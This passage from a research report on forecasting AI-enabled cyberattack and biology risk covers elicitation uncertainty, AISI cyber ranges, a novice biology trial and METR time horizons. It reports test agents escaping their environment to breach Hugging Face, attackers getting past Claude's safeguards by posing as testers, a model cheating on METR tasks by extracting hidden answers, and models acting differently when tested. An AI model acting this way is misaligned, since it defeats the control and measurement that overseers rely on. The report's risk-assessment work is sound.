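New kinds of attack are also hard to forecast because SaferAI's estimates start from a Baseline. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking a uranium plant's control systems, which they assume does not happen today. The Baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are therefore zero, and multiplying them still gives zero. Forecasters would have to choose absolute numbers with no past cases to guide them. They could not even write down the question for an attack that nobody has thought of.

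Model uncertainty is doubt about whether a calculation has the right structure, separate from doubt about its inputs. A Monte Carlo simulation cannot reveal it, because every run uses the same structure. The published ranges therefore include little of the uncertainty about reactions or new kinds of attack, except where individual experts allowed for them in their answers.

### How doubts compound

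Moderate doubts about several factors can combine into a large doubt about their product. An invented example uses the attack from the start of this report, with 200 attackers, 10 attempts each, a 2% chance of success and $50,000 of damage, but now treats these numbers as medians of uncertain quantities. Each quantity follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. The standard deviation, σ, measures the width of that curve.

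Suppose σ is 0.2 for each factor, measured in powers of ten. The top of each factor's 90% interval is then about 4.5 times the bottom. If the errors are independent, the variances (σ²) add up:

**σ of the total = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄²)**

**top ÷ bottom of the 90% interval = 10^(3.29 × σ of the total)**

**mean ÷ median = 10^(1.15 × (σ of the total)²)**

The total has a σ of 0.4, and the top of its 90% interval is about 21 times the bottom. Suppose AI raises the medians to 250 attackers, 16 attempts and a 5% chance of success. Forecasters know less about these three factors, so σ doubles to 0.4 for each. The estimate of damage per success doesn't change.

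| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss per year | $2 million | $10 million |
| σ of the total | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 90% interval | $0.44 million to $9.1 million | $0.65 million to $154 million |
| Top ÷ bottom | 21 | 236 |
| Mean ÷ median | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Mean loss per year | $3.1 million | $40 million |

The median loss rises fivefold and the mean loss thirteenfold. The extra factor of 2.6 in the mean comes entirely from the wider uncertainty. The interval widens equally in both directions on a logarithmic scale, but in dollars it extends much further above the median than below it, so the high values pull up the mean. With AI, about 80% of the possible values lie below the mean of $40 million.

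Murray and colleagues' charts show uplift as the mean loss with AI divided by the mean loss without it. A high ratio may mean that experts expect much more damage, are much less sure how much to expect, or both. A ratio of medians would mostly isolate the first change. But the mean is still the right figure for someone who must pay for all the losses, such as an insurer covering many firms, provided the upper part of the distribution is believable.

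Better knowledge of one factor still leaves a wide interval. If research established the exact number of attackers in the example, the ratio between the top and bottom of the interval would fall from 236 to 94. Bringing it back to 21 would require halving σ for all three factors that AI had made more uncertain.

### Errors that move together

Independent errors partly cancel, because overestimates of some factors often offset underestimates of others. Errors about future AI may not cancel in this way. A forecaster who overestimates how well benchmark skills transfer to real attacks will probably also overestimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the success rate.

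Correlation measures how closely two errors move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always rise and fall in step. If every pair of errors has the same correlation, *ρ*, the total variance is the sum of the four variances plus 2*ρ* times the sum of σᵢσⱼ over all six pairs. For the invented attack, this gives:

| Correlation | Top ÷ bottom without AI | Top ÷ bottom with AI | Mean ÷ median with AI |
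|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 236 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 46 | about 900 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 120 | about 4,600 | 27 |
| 1 | about 430 | about 40,000 | 180 |

With AI and a correlation of 0.5, the 90% interval runs from about $150,000 to $680 million around the same median of $10 million. The mean is about $270 million, even though no expert has changed an estimate or range. When the interval is this wide, the mean depends mostly on the far end of the curve, where nobody has data, so a forecaster would do better to report the interval than to rely on the mean.

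Correlation can also narrow the interval. If more attempts led defenders to filter them better, a high number of attempts would go with a low success rate. For two factors, each with a σ of 0.4, the top of the interval for their product is 73 times the bottom if the errors are independent, 190 times if the correlation is 0.5, and 21 times if it is −0.5.

The SaferAI simulation captures only part of the correlation between factors. It draws one expert at a time, which preserves the links between that expert's best guesses. But it then draws each factor independently from within the expert's ranges, so it does not represent an expert's belief that being wrong about transfer would mean being wrong about all of these factors.

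Jackson and colleagues say the assumption of independence is common in current risk models but "rarely justified". Replacing it with estimated correlations requires many more estimates, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of factors. Five factors have ten pairs, and ten factors have 45. Asking SaferAI's experts for every correlation at all five capability levels would have added 225 estimates to the 50 each expert made per round.

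### How much of the spread comes from the method?

Whether uncertainty grows with capability can depend on how it is measured. In the simulated experts' results for ransomware against small firms, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of total loss grew from about $1.7 billion at the SOTA level to $2.9 billion at the saturated level, but the ratio between those percentiles fell from 199 to 96.

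Probabilities can't exceed 100%, which may be why the human panel's disagreement about them stayed level while its disagreement about quantities grew. Suppose estimates of a success rate range from 1% to 10% for a weak AI and from 50% to 95% for a strong one. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates grows from 9 to 45 percentage points, but their ratio falls from 10 to 1.9. For expected loss, the ratio matters rather than the gap, because the loss is proportional to the success rate. Steady disagreement about probabilities is therefore poor evidence that the experts were equally sure about weak and strong AI.

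Nine experts are also too few to measure spread precisely. If they were a random sample from a population whose views followed a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the population's standard deviation would run from about 0.7 to 1.9 times the sample value. But they were volunteers, and the 34 specialists who did not take part may have had different views.

With a small panel, a single expert can also have a large effect on the tails. Each of the nine experts supplies about 11% of the simulated values, so if one expert's estimates are far above everyone else's, those estimates alone determine everything above roughly the 89th percentile. The tails could then grow because that one person became more alarmed as the tasks became harder. Repeating the simulation nine times, leaving out a different expert each time, would show whether this had happened.

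Finally, the PERT curves used for quantities stop at a fixed maximum, so a single expert's curve cannot include a rare, enormous value beyond it. Multiplication has the opposite effect, producing a long upper tail even from fairly symmetrical factors. In the invented example, the rescaled 95th percentile, the previous section's measure of tail weight, rises from 2.7 to 5.2 as σ grows from 0.40 to 0.72. Growing relative uncertainty would therefore produce heavier tails, but their exact shape depends partly on the fitted curves and the multiplication.

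| Reported result | Objections it survives | Objections that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: ratio of highest to lowest answer rose from 1.2 to 2 | Change of scale, ceiling, fitted curves | Only five people judged the hardest task, in two separate groups |
| Human panel: disagreement about quantities grew | Ceiling | Variance grows with the estimates; nine people |
| Human panel: disagreement about probabilities stayed level | None clearly | The ceiling may hide growing doubt; nine people |
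| Human panel: total loss had heavier tails | Change of scale | Fitted curves; one expert may supply the tail |
| Nine scenarios: curves became flatter | None clearly | Dollar spread grows with the estimates; mostly simulated experts |

The pilot result and the heavier tails are the best evidence that relative uncertainty grew, and each avoids a weakness of the other. Pilot participants gave single numbers, so no curves were fitted, and the later panel did not split people into groups that never compared answers. But both panels were very small.

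### When uncertainty could shrink

The range of estimates does not have to widen as AI becomes more capable. If an AI were so good that an attack step could hardly fail, experts would agree on a success probability near 100%. Some members of the human panel gave estimates almost that high for the final technical step of the ransomware attack, because criminals who had got that far with such an AI would rarely fail there.

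If AI made success certain at the five technical steps whose Baseline chances are below 85%, and left the other four steps unchanged, the overall success rate would rise ninefold, from 6.4% to about 59%. An expert who was sure the AI was that good would have little doubt about the success rate, but might have no idea how many people would use the AI.

The simulated panel's 90% range for the success rate went from 0.4–15% at the SOTA level to 1.3–18% at the saturated level. The ratio between the ends of the range fell from 34 to 13 because the low end roughly tripled while the high end rose only slightly. This fall accounts for much of the fall in the ratio for total loss.

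Quantities can have practical ceilings too. The small firms in the ransomware scenario have yearly revenues of $10 million to $50 million. Experts noted that criminals already base their demands on what a company can afford, and that a larger demand may just force it to close. So a forecaster who is very unsure what an AI can do may still be fairly sure of the most a single victim could pay. A ceiling on the total across all victims is harder to estimate, because the total also depends on the number of attacks.

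### Narrow questions or one direct question?

All these results depend on breaking the forecast into parts. In an online discussion of SaferAI's project, a critic argued that forecasters would probably get better totals by describing an AI to experts and asking them directly how much damage to expect each year. The experts could then use everything they knew about the system, whereas a benchmark score captures only a little of it. They could also allow for effects that the multiplication leaves out, such as a surge of attacks once crime becomes more profitable, or falling returns as defenders invest.

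The SaferAI team replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and agree on. The team also wanted to know where risk comes from, so that defenders can decide which steps to strengthen, and a single total would not show this. But it was unsure whether combining better answers to narrow questions produces a better overall estimate.

The critic thought that easier consensus was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree about every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts combine, and the organisers' formula hides that disagreement. Suppose three experts all expect 4,000 attempts, a 5% success rate and $50,000 of damage per success. The formula gives $10 million for all three. But when asked directly for the total, they give answers that differ by a factor of 20. The first says $3 million because she expects defenders to adapt, the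 second says $10 million, and the third says $60 million because he expects the profits to attract many more criminals.

The team answered that experts might give different totals because they were imagining different situations, and that narrow questions make it easier to ensure that everyone is considering the same one. This is an advantage, but it doesn't solve the critic's problem. If nobody knows how defenders will react, a range based on one fixed assumption leaves out that uncertainty. The team accepted that the biggest drawback of its risk models was probably that they were static. It also accepted that letting experts interpret the situation for themselves might usefully average over many assumptions, though it had not tested this.

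To support asking narrow questions, the team cited a standard textbook on elicitation, which cites studies from 1988, 1994 and 1996. The team acknowledged that these studies were old and might not apply to this kind of risk model. Decomposition helps when people know the parts much better than the whole. If a direct estimate of total loss has a σ of 0.6, multiplying four independent estimates with equal σ gives a narrower error only if that σ is below 0.3. If the four errors are perfectly correlated, it has to be below 0.15. Forecasters may meet that standard at Baseline, where some of the parts have records. None of the parts have records at the saturated level, so success with decomposition on familiar questions would be weak evidence that it works there.

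The best test would ask the same experts both kinds of question. GovAI's worm survey used both methods, but the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable because its risk model covered the first major attack, while its headline direct estimates covered total yearly damage. SaferAI hopes to check its narrow estimates against direct ones, but had lacked the time and money to do so. A single scenario had taken eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

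Researchers could then divide each expert's direct estimate by the product of their narrow estimates. A ratio of 1 would mean the expert thought the formula left out nothing important. If the ratios varied more between experts at the saturated level than at Baseline, that would be evidence that model uncertainty grows with capability, which the present ranges cannot show.

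## What does direct evidence about current systems establish?

Researchers can partly check forecasts about existing AI by observation. They can test a system on isolated tasks, run it in a mock company network, or compare volunteers who use it with volunteers who don't. They can also study real attacks and add up victims' losses. This evidence now establishes that AI can carry out long attacks on weakly defended networks. It provides much less information about how often such attacks happen or how much damage AI adds, and some of the evidence goes out of date within months.

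The table orders the evidence roughly by how many assumptions separate it from harm, starting with the most.

| Evidence | What it observes | What a forecaster must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Whether an AI solves isolated tasks with known answers | How well the tasks match real attack steps, whether the AI can link them, how well people can use it, how defenders respond, how many people attack and what each success costs |
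| Realistic simulations | Whether an AI completes a chain of steps in a mock environment | How closely real targets resemble the mock one, how well people can use the AI, how defenders respond, how many people attack and what each success costs |
| Controlled trials with people | Whether people do better with AI than without it | How closely volunteers resemble attackers, what the trial left out, how many people would try and what damage they would do |
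| Recorded incidents | That a particular attack happened | How many others went unnoticed, how much damage they did, and what would have happened without AI |
| Loss statistics | The damage that victims reported | How much damage went unreported, and how much of the total was due to AI |

Evidence that requires fewer assumptions can still be less precise. A small trial can leave more doubt about the size of an effect than a large benchmark leaves about a score. Evidence closer to harm also tends to arrive later, because trials take months and no one can count victims' losses until they occur.

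### The gap between tests and real use

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evaluation gap," in which results from pre-release tests do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which covers evidence published before December 2025.

Tests can overstate how much an AI would help an attacker. A model may have seen the answers in training, and most cyber tests cover single skills rather than a whole attack. Results from tests that let a model read a program's source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code is hidden. One AI system that finished in the top 3% of picoCTF, a hacking competition for secondary-school students, solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a harder professional competition.

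Other errors make AI look weaker than it is. A model working alone may fail because of a problem that a human partner could easily fix. Outside testers reportedly added software that helps a model use tools and organise its work, and found greater cyber skills than developers had found before release. Some models also behave differently when they detect signs of a test. A forecaster can't correct for the evaluation gap by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because even the direction of the error varies.

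People who use AI can also misjudge its value. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which experienced programmers believed AI was making them more productive, although it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. This is a reason to be cautious about expert elicitation, which relies on specialists' impressions of how much AI would help someone else.

### A simulated attack on a company

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI can link many skills in a cyber range, a mock computer network for practising attacks and defence. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

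In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first results in which a model completed an attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

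Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete the attack, but not how reliably. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% with three successes in ten, and 26% to 88% with six. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

These wide intervals matter for a dispute described in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, partly because GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Results on The Last Ones don't settle the dispute, because GPT-5.5 equalled the older version of Mythos Preview and ten attempts are too few to separate GPT-5.5 clearly from the newer version. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of a difference, because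 the newer version completed it in three of ten attempts and no model had completed it before.

Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly raise a model's chance of completing a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to complete the attack 30% of the time, and a 98.4% chance to complete it 60% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows how a model that seems only slightly better on isolated tasks could complete twice as many attacks.

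The success rate on the range is also very different from the chance that a real attack succeeds. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker must first obtain. The network has no defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. As a hypothetical example, if attackers get into half the companies they target and 80% of intrusions go unnoticed for long enough to finish the attack, a 30% success rate inside the network gives an overall rate of 12%. If attackers get into only 5% of companies and 20% of intrusions go unnoticed, the overall rate is 0.3%. Results from the range don't indicate which case is more realistic.

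Other features of the test may lead forecasters to underestimate the risk. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on the amount of text it could process, so attackers who set a higher limit might do better. They could also try many targets. At a 30% success rate, ten independent attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success, provided that failures did not alert anyone. AISI concluded in April that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

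### A trial with novices

The AI in AISI's range works alone, so the results do not show how much it would help a person. Researchers can measure that by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI and comparing how they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience.

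For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

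The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI reducing the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. If two more people with AI had completed all three tasks, the ratio would have been 1.18.

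Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, far more than actually did. With about 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. But only 6.6% succeeded without AI, and at that rate they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller rise, by a factor of 1.4, they would need roughly 1,300 people in each group.

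Some other results suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of them reached each of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, except one. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It passed when the researchers counted only people with good attendance, but with several tasks and two ways of counting participants, one such result could easily arise by chance.

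To make better use of the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means that, given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. The upper limit happens to match that of the main outcome, but it refers to a typical single task rather than to completing all three core tasks.

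The credible interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the analysis does not show that AI helped. The interval also includes a 40% increase and even a doubling, so the analysis does not rule out a modest benefit. Under the model, the probability of some benefit was 85.5%. But Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after they knew few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

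A forecaster who entered "no effect" in a risk model because the trial's main result was not significant would be misreading the trial. Entering the whole range from 0.74 to 2.62 would be better. The trial does make a fivefold improvement on a typical task very unlikely for these users with these models.

The trial also illustrates the evaluation gap. Hong and colleagues selected models that did well on biology benchmarks, but novices often failed to get useful help from them. In one task the models frequently gave the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and the novices may not have known enough to spot the errors. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

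A forecaster would still have to make several assumptions to turn these results into an estimate of the risk of harm. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, divided the work into separate tasks, and simplified some of them. Someone working alone would have to set up a laboratory and combine all the steps, and AI might help more or less with those parts than with the tasks in the trial.

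### What two incidents prove

Evidence from real attacks does not depend on how realistic a test is. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* made one such attack public in November 2025, two months after the company detected suspicious activity. According to the law firm Paul Weiss' summary, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which got past the safeguards of Anthropic's chatbot Claude by posing as a cybersecurity firm testing defences. Anthropic said Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

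In the second case, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) published a notice about the incident on 21 July. According to Underhill (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, the models were running with reduced safeguards, and an internal research model was responsible for most of the activity.

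One confirmed case disproves a claim that something cannot happen. In work published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system conducting a cyberattack from start to finish in the real world. The Hugging Face breach made that statement out of date five months later. A forecaster who had put the chance of such an attack at zero would have to raise it, but the breach alone would not show by how much.

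To estimate how often attacks happen, forecasters need to know how many took place, including those nobody noticed. Suppose attacks of one kind happen at random, and observers record one in a year. Even if they miss nothing, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly average runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. If the share they notice could be anywhere from one in two to one in a hundred, the plausible range widens to 0.05 to 560.

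A large share of incidents may go unnoticed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI was running these agents itself, and outsiders usually have much less chance of recognising AI activity. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that an independent investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research covered only 7 to 13 July. The investigation therefore could not provide a count for a longer period.

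Known incidents are not a random sample. Anthropic could investigate the espionage campaign because the attackers used its model, but no developer can watch attackers who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers. The Hugging Face breach involved reduced safeguards and an internal research model, so it is a poor guide to how often criminals using public products succeed.

Incidents also lack a comparison group. A state-sponsored group might have attacked many of the same 30 targets with human staff, more slowly or at greater cost. The 80–90% figure measures how the attackers divided the work between people and AI, not how much less they would have achieved without AI. An AI could do most of the work in an attack that would have happened anyway, or only a small part of an attack that would have been impossible without it.

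SaferAI's risk models could represent an attack like the espionage campaign. But the Hugging Face breach had no human attacker, so a formula that starts with the number of attackers would not count it.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported in December that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. These reports make it harder to dismiss the earlier cases as oddities. But news reports can become more common because attacks increase, investigators get better at recognising AI, or victims become more willing to speak.

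### Working back from losses to AI

Loss statistics measure the harm that forecasts are about, but they do not separate the part due to AI. Suppose recorded losses from a type of crime rise from $100 million to $130 million in a year. If losses would have reached $125 million without AI, then AI added $5 million. If better defences would have cut them to $90 million without AI, then AI added $40 million. Once criminals use AI widely, nobody can observe what losses would have been without it, so the recorded total is not enough to determine how much AI added.

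Attack counts have the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues cite an industry report that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87% in a year. They judge that AI contributed only modestly to the growth in data theft and ransomware, and that other causes probably mattered more. They also warn that apparent increases in attacks may partly reflect better detection.

Loss statistics can still rule out extreme estimates. For example, an estimate that AI has already added $10 billion to losses from a type of crime is wrong if total losses from that crime were reliably below $1 billion. Moderate effects are harder to detect, especially when losses vary widely from year to year for other reasons.

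### How quickly the evidence expires

A risk forecast for late 2026 needs evidence about the AI systems available then. The biology trial began in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available to participants about two weeks before it ended. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published the results and noted that newer systems built for biology made far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, one of the weaknesses that had held participants back. They also expected novices to get better at using AI.

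The upper limit of 2.62 therefore does not apply to later models. A forecaster could start from the trial's range but should widen it, mostly upwards. The forecaster must again judge how far, because the trial did not measure how the benefit to novices changes as models improve.

Evidence that an AI cannot do something is particularly short-lived. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April 2026, but AISI reported in May that a newer version with the same name had succeeded. Evidence of success lasts longer, because a model that has completed a simulated attack can do so again. Even if the model keeps this capability, the risk may fall if defenders fix the weaknesses it exploited or developers restrict access to the model.

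AISI's April finding about weakly defended networks was also soon out of date. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Both models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to the Jakarta Post.

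The new result only partly answers the question AISI left open in April. The simulated network may have been more secure than those of many real organisations, but no human team was defending it. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the test neither proves that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation nor provides evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

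## What can be measured once a benchmark is saturated?

Both GPT-6 models solved AISI's Zero Energy range in every completed run, so repeating the test could not show which of them is better, or how much harder a network either could take over. Cybench, one of the two benchmarks behind SaferAI's estimates, has the same problem. The best system had solved 55% of its tasks in October 2025, but by June 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated it, according to Epoch AI. Researchers can still learn something about systems that have saturated a test, but their estimates then depend less on scores and more on assumptions.

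### What a perfect score proves

Suppose an AI solves all 40 tasks in a test. If its true success rate on comparable tasks is *p*, its chance of a perfect score is *p*⁴⁰. When *p* is 92.8%, that chance is 5%, so a perfect score supports a true rate above about 93%, with 95% confidence. The result sets no upper limit on that rate and provides no information about harder tasks.

Even on comparable tasks, small differences in success rate near the top of a benchmark can matter a great deal. An AI with a 97% success rate has a 30% chance of a perfect score, and one with a 99.9% rate has a 96% chance, so a perfect score is only weak evidence that an AI has the higher rate. But over 32 independent steps, the length of The Last Ones, the first AI would finish 38% of the time and the second 97%.

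To say anything about harder tasks, researchers need a model of how success depends on difficulty. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, puts ability and difficulty on the same scale:

**P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))**

*P* is the chance of solving a task, *θ* is the AI's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, and the slope *a* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get harder. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Each task provides this much information about ability:

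**information = a² × P × (1 − P)**

The information is greatest when *P* is 50% and approaches zero when success is nearly certain, because a result that everyone expected can hardly change an estimate. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. For 40 equally difficult tasks with a slope of 1:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of solving each task | Average score out of 40 | Chance of a perfect score | Standard error of ability |
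|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20 | almost zero | 0.32 |
| 2 | 88% | 35.2 | 0.6% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 39.3 | 48% | 1.19 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 39.9 | 91% | 3.2 |

The last two standard errors are rough, because uncertainty near the ceiling is lopsided. After a perfect score, we can be 95% confident that ability is at least 2.6 units above the tasks' difficulty. But the higher the assumed ability, the better it fits a perfect score, so the best-fitting ability is infinite. Any finite estimate requires other data or an assumption.

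### METR's time horizons near the end of the scale

METR, which tests how much AI systems can do on their own, applies a similar model to software tasks. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled human needs to complete it. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which METR expects it to have a 50% chance of success. The AI usually works several times faster than a human on the tasks it completes.

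METR gives a 95% confidence interval for each horizon. The last column shows the interval's upper bound divided by its lower bound.

| AI system | 50% time horizon | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 4.3 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 6.5 |
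| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, runs with cheating discarded | 71 hours | about 877 |

The newest systems have the widest intervals, but the width does not increase steadily. GPT-4's interval is as wide as Claude Opus 4.5's, although GPT-4's horizon was far shorter than the longest tasks. The method also differs between rows, because the first four predate a correction that METR made in March 2026.

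The width of the interval depends heavily on the test. With METR's original 170 tasks, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, a ratio of 11.5. In January 2026, METR introduced a suite of 228 tasks, which raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the ratio fell to 4.3 (METR, 2026).

The new suite soon had too few difficult tasks as well. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks last 16 hours or more, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

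With so few long tasks, how a handful of runs are scored can decide the result. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gives an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those runs instead removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks and gives an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

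The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so that figure comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond the data. If the cheating is counted as success, the central estimate is above 270 hours.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing systems. That is a reasonable way to narrow the range, but a forecaster can't then use the narrowed estimate as independent evidence that the trend has continued.

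### How the choice of curve changes the result

In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the time-horizon study's main authors complained that many people overstate the precision of its measurements. METR's intervals mainly reflect uncertainty about which tasks happen to be in the suite. METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling tasks and attempts from its data and fitting the same type of curve each time, so they leave out model uncertainty, including doubt about whether the curve has the right shape.

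In March 2026, METR (2026) examined how much other reasonable choices would change the results. Its standard curve is the item response formula with the logarithm of time as the scale:

**P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))**

**80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)**

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon and *β* is the slope. A smaller *β* means a flatter curve and a larger gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

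The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. A few such failures can lengthen the estimated 50% horizon, because they flatten the fitted curve so that it reaches 50% at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours that might correct the error.

METR demonstrated this by changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The mistake METR corrected in March had a similar effect, because METR's calculation penalised steep curves. Removing the penalty lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

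| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| All tasks, corrected for errors in task length | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

METR suspects that the 40% drop just shows how much a few tasks can matter. Most of the drop came from a small group of machine-learning research tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did particularly well. Public tasks can also inflate a result if an AI has seen them in training, but Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

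The correction for task length addresses errors in the recorded times. People differ in speed, and METR has to estimate the length of tasks that nobody has completed under timed conditions. About 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore likely to be shorter than recorded, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems.

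METR added more random error to the lengths, observed how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. The correction is very uncertain because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

Most of METR's alternatives gave estimates inside its published intervals, and METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. But the alternatives mostly lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems and often raised the 80% horizons. So a forecaster should not treat overestimates and underestimates as equally likely, or assume that a flaw affects both horizons in the same way.

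### When an AI solves the longest tasks every time

AISI reached a similar limit with its narrow cyber tasks. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six in every attempt, and solved the sixth in every attempt once AISI removed the token limit.

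Repeated attempts show that the systems solve these six tasks reliably, but six is a small sample of all comparable tasks. By the same calculation as for 40 out of 40, solving six out of six supports only the claim that the success rate across such tasks is above 61%.

Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate time horizons. The limit makes the tasks harder, so systems fail often enough to be compared. But newer systems gain the most from larger token budgets, so results under the limit probably understate their lead over older ones.

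### How common is saturation?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. They compared the gap between the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, with the standard error (SE) of that gap:

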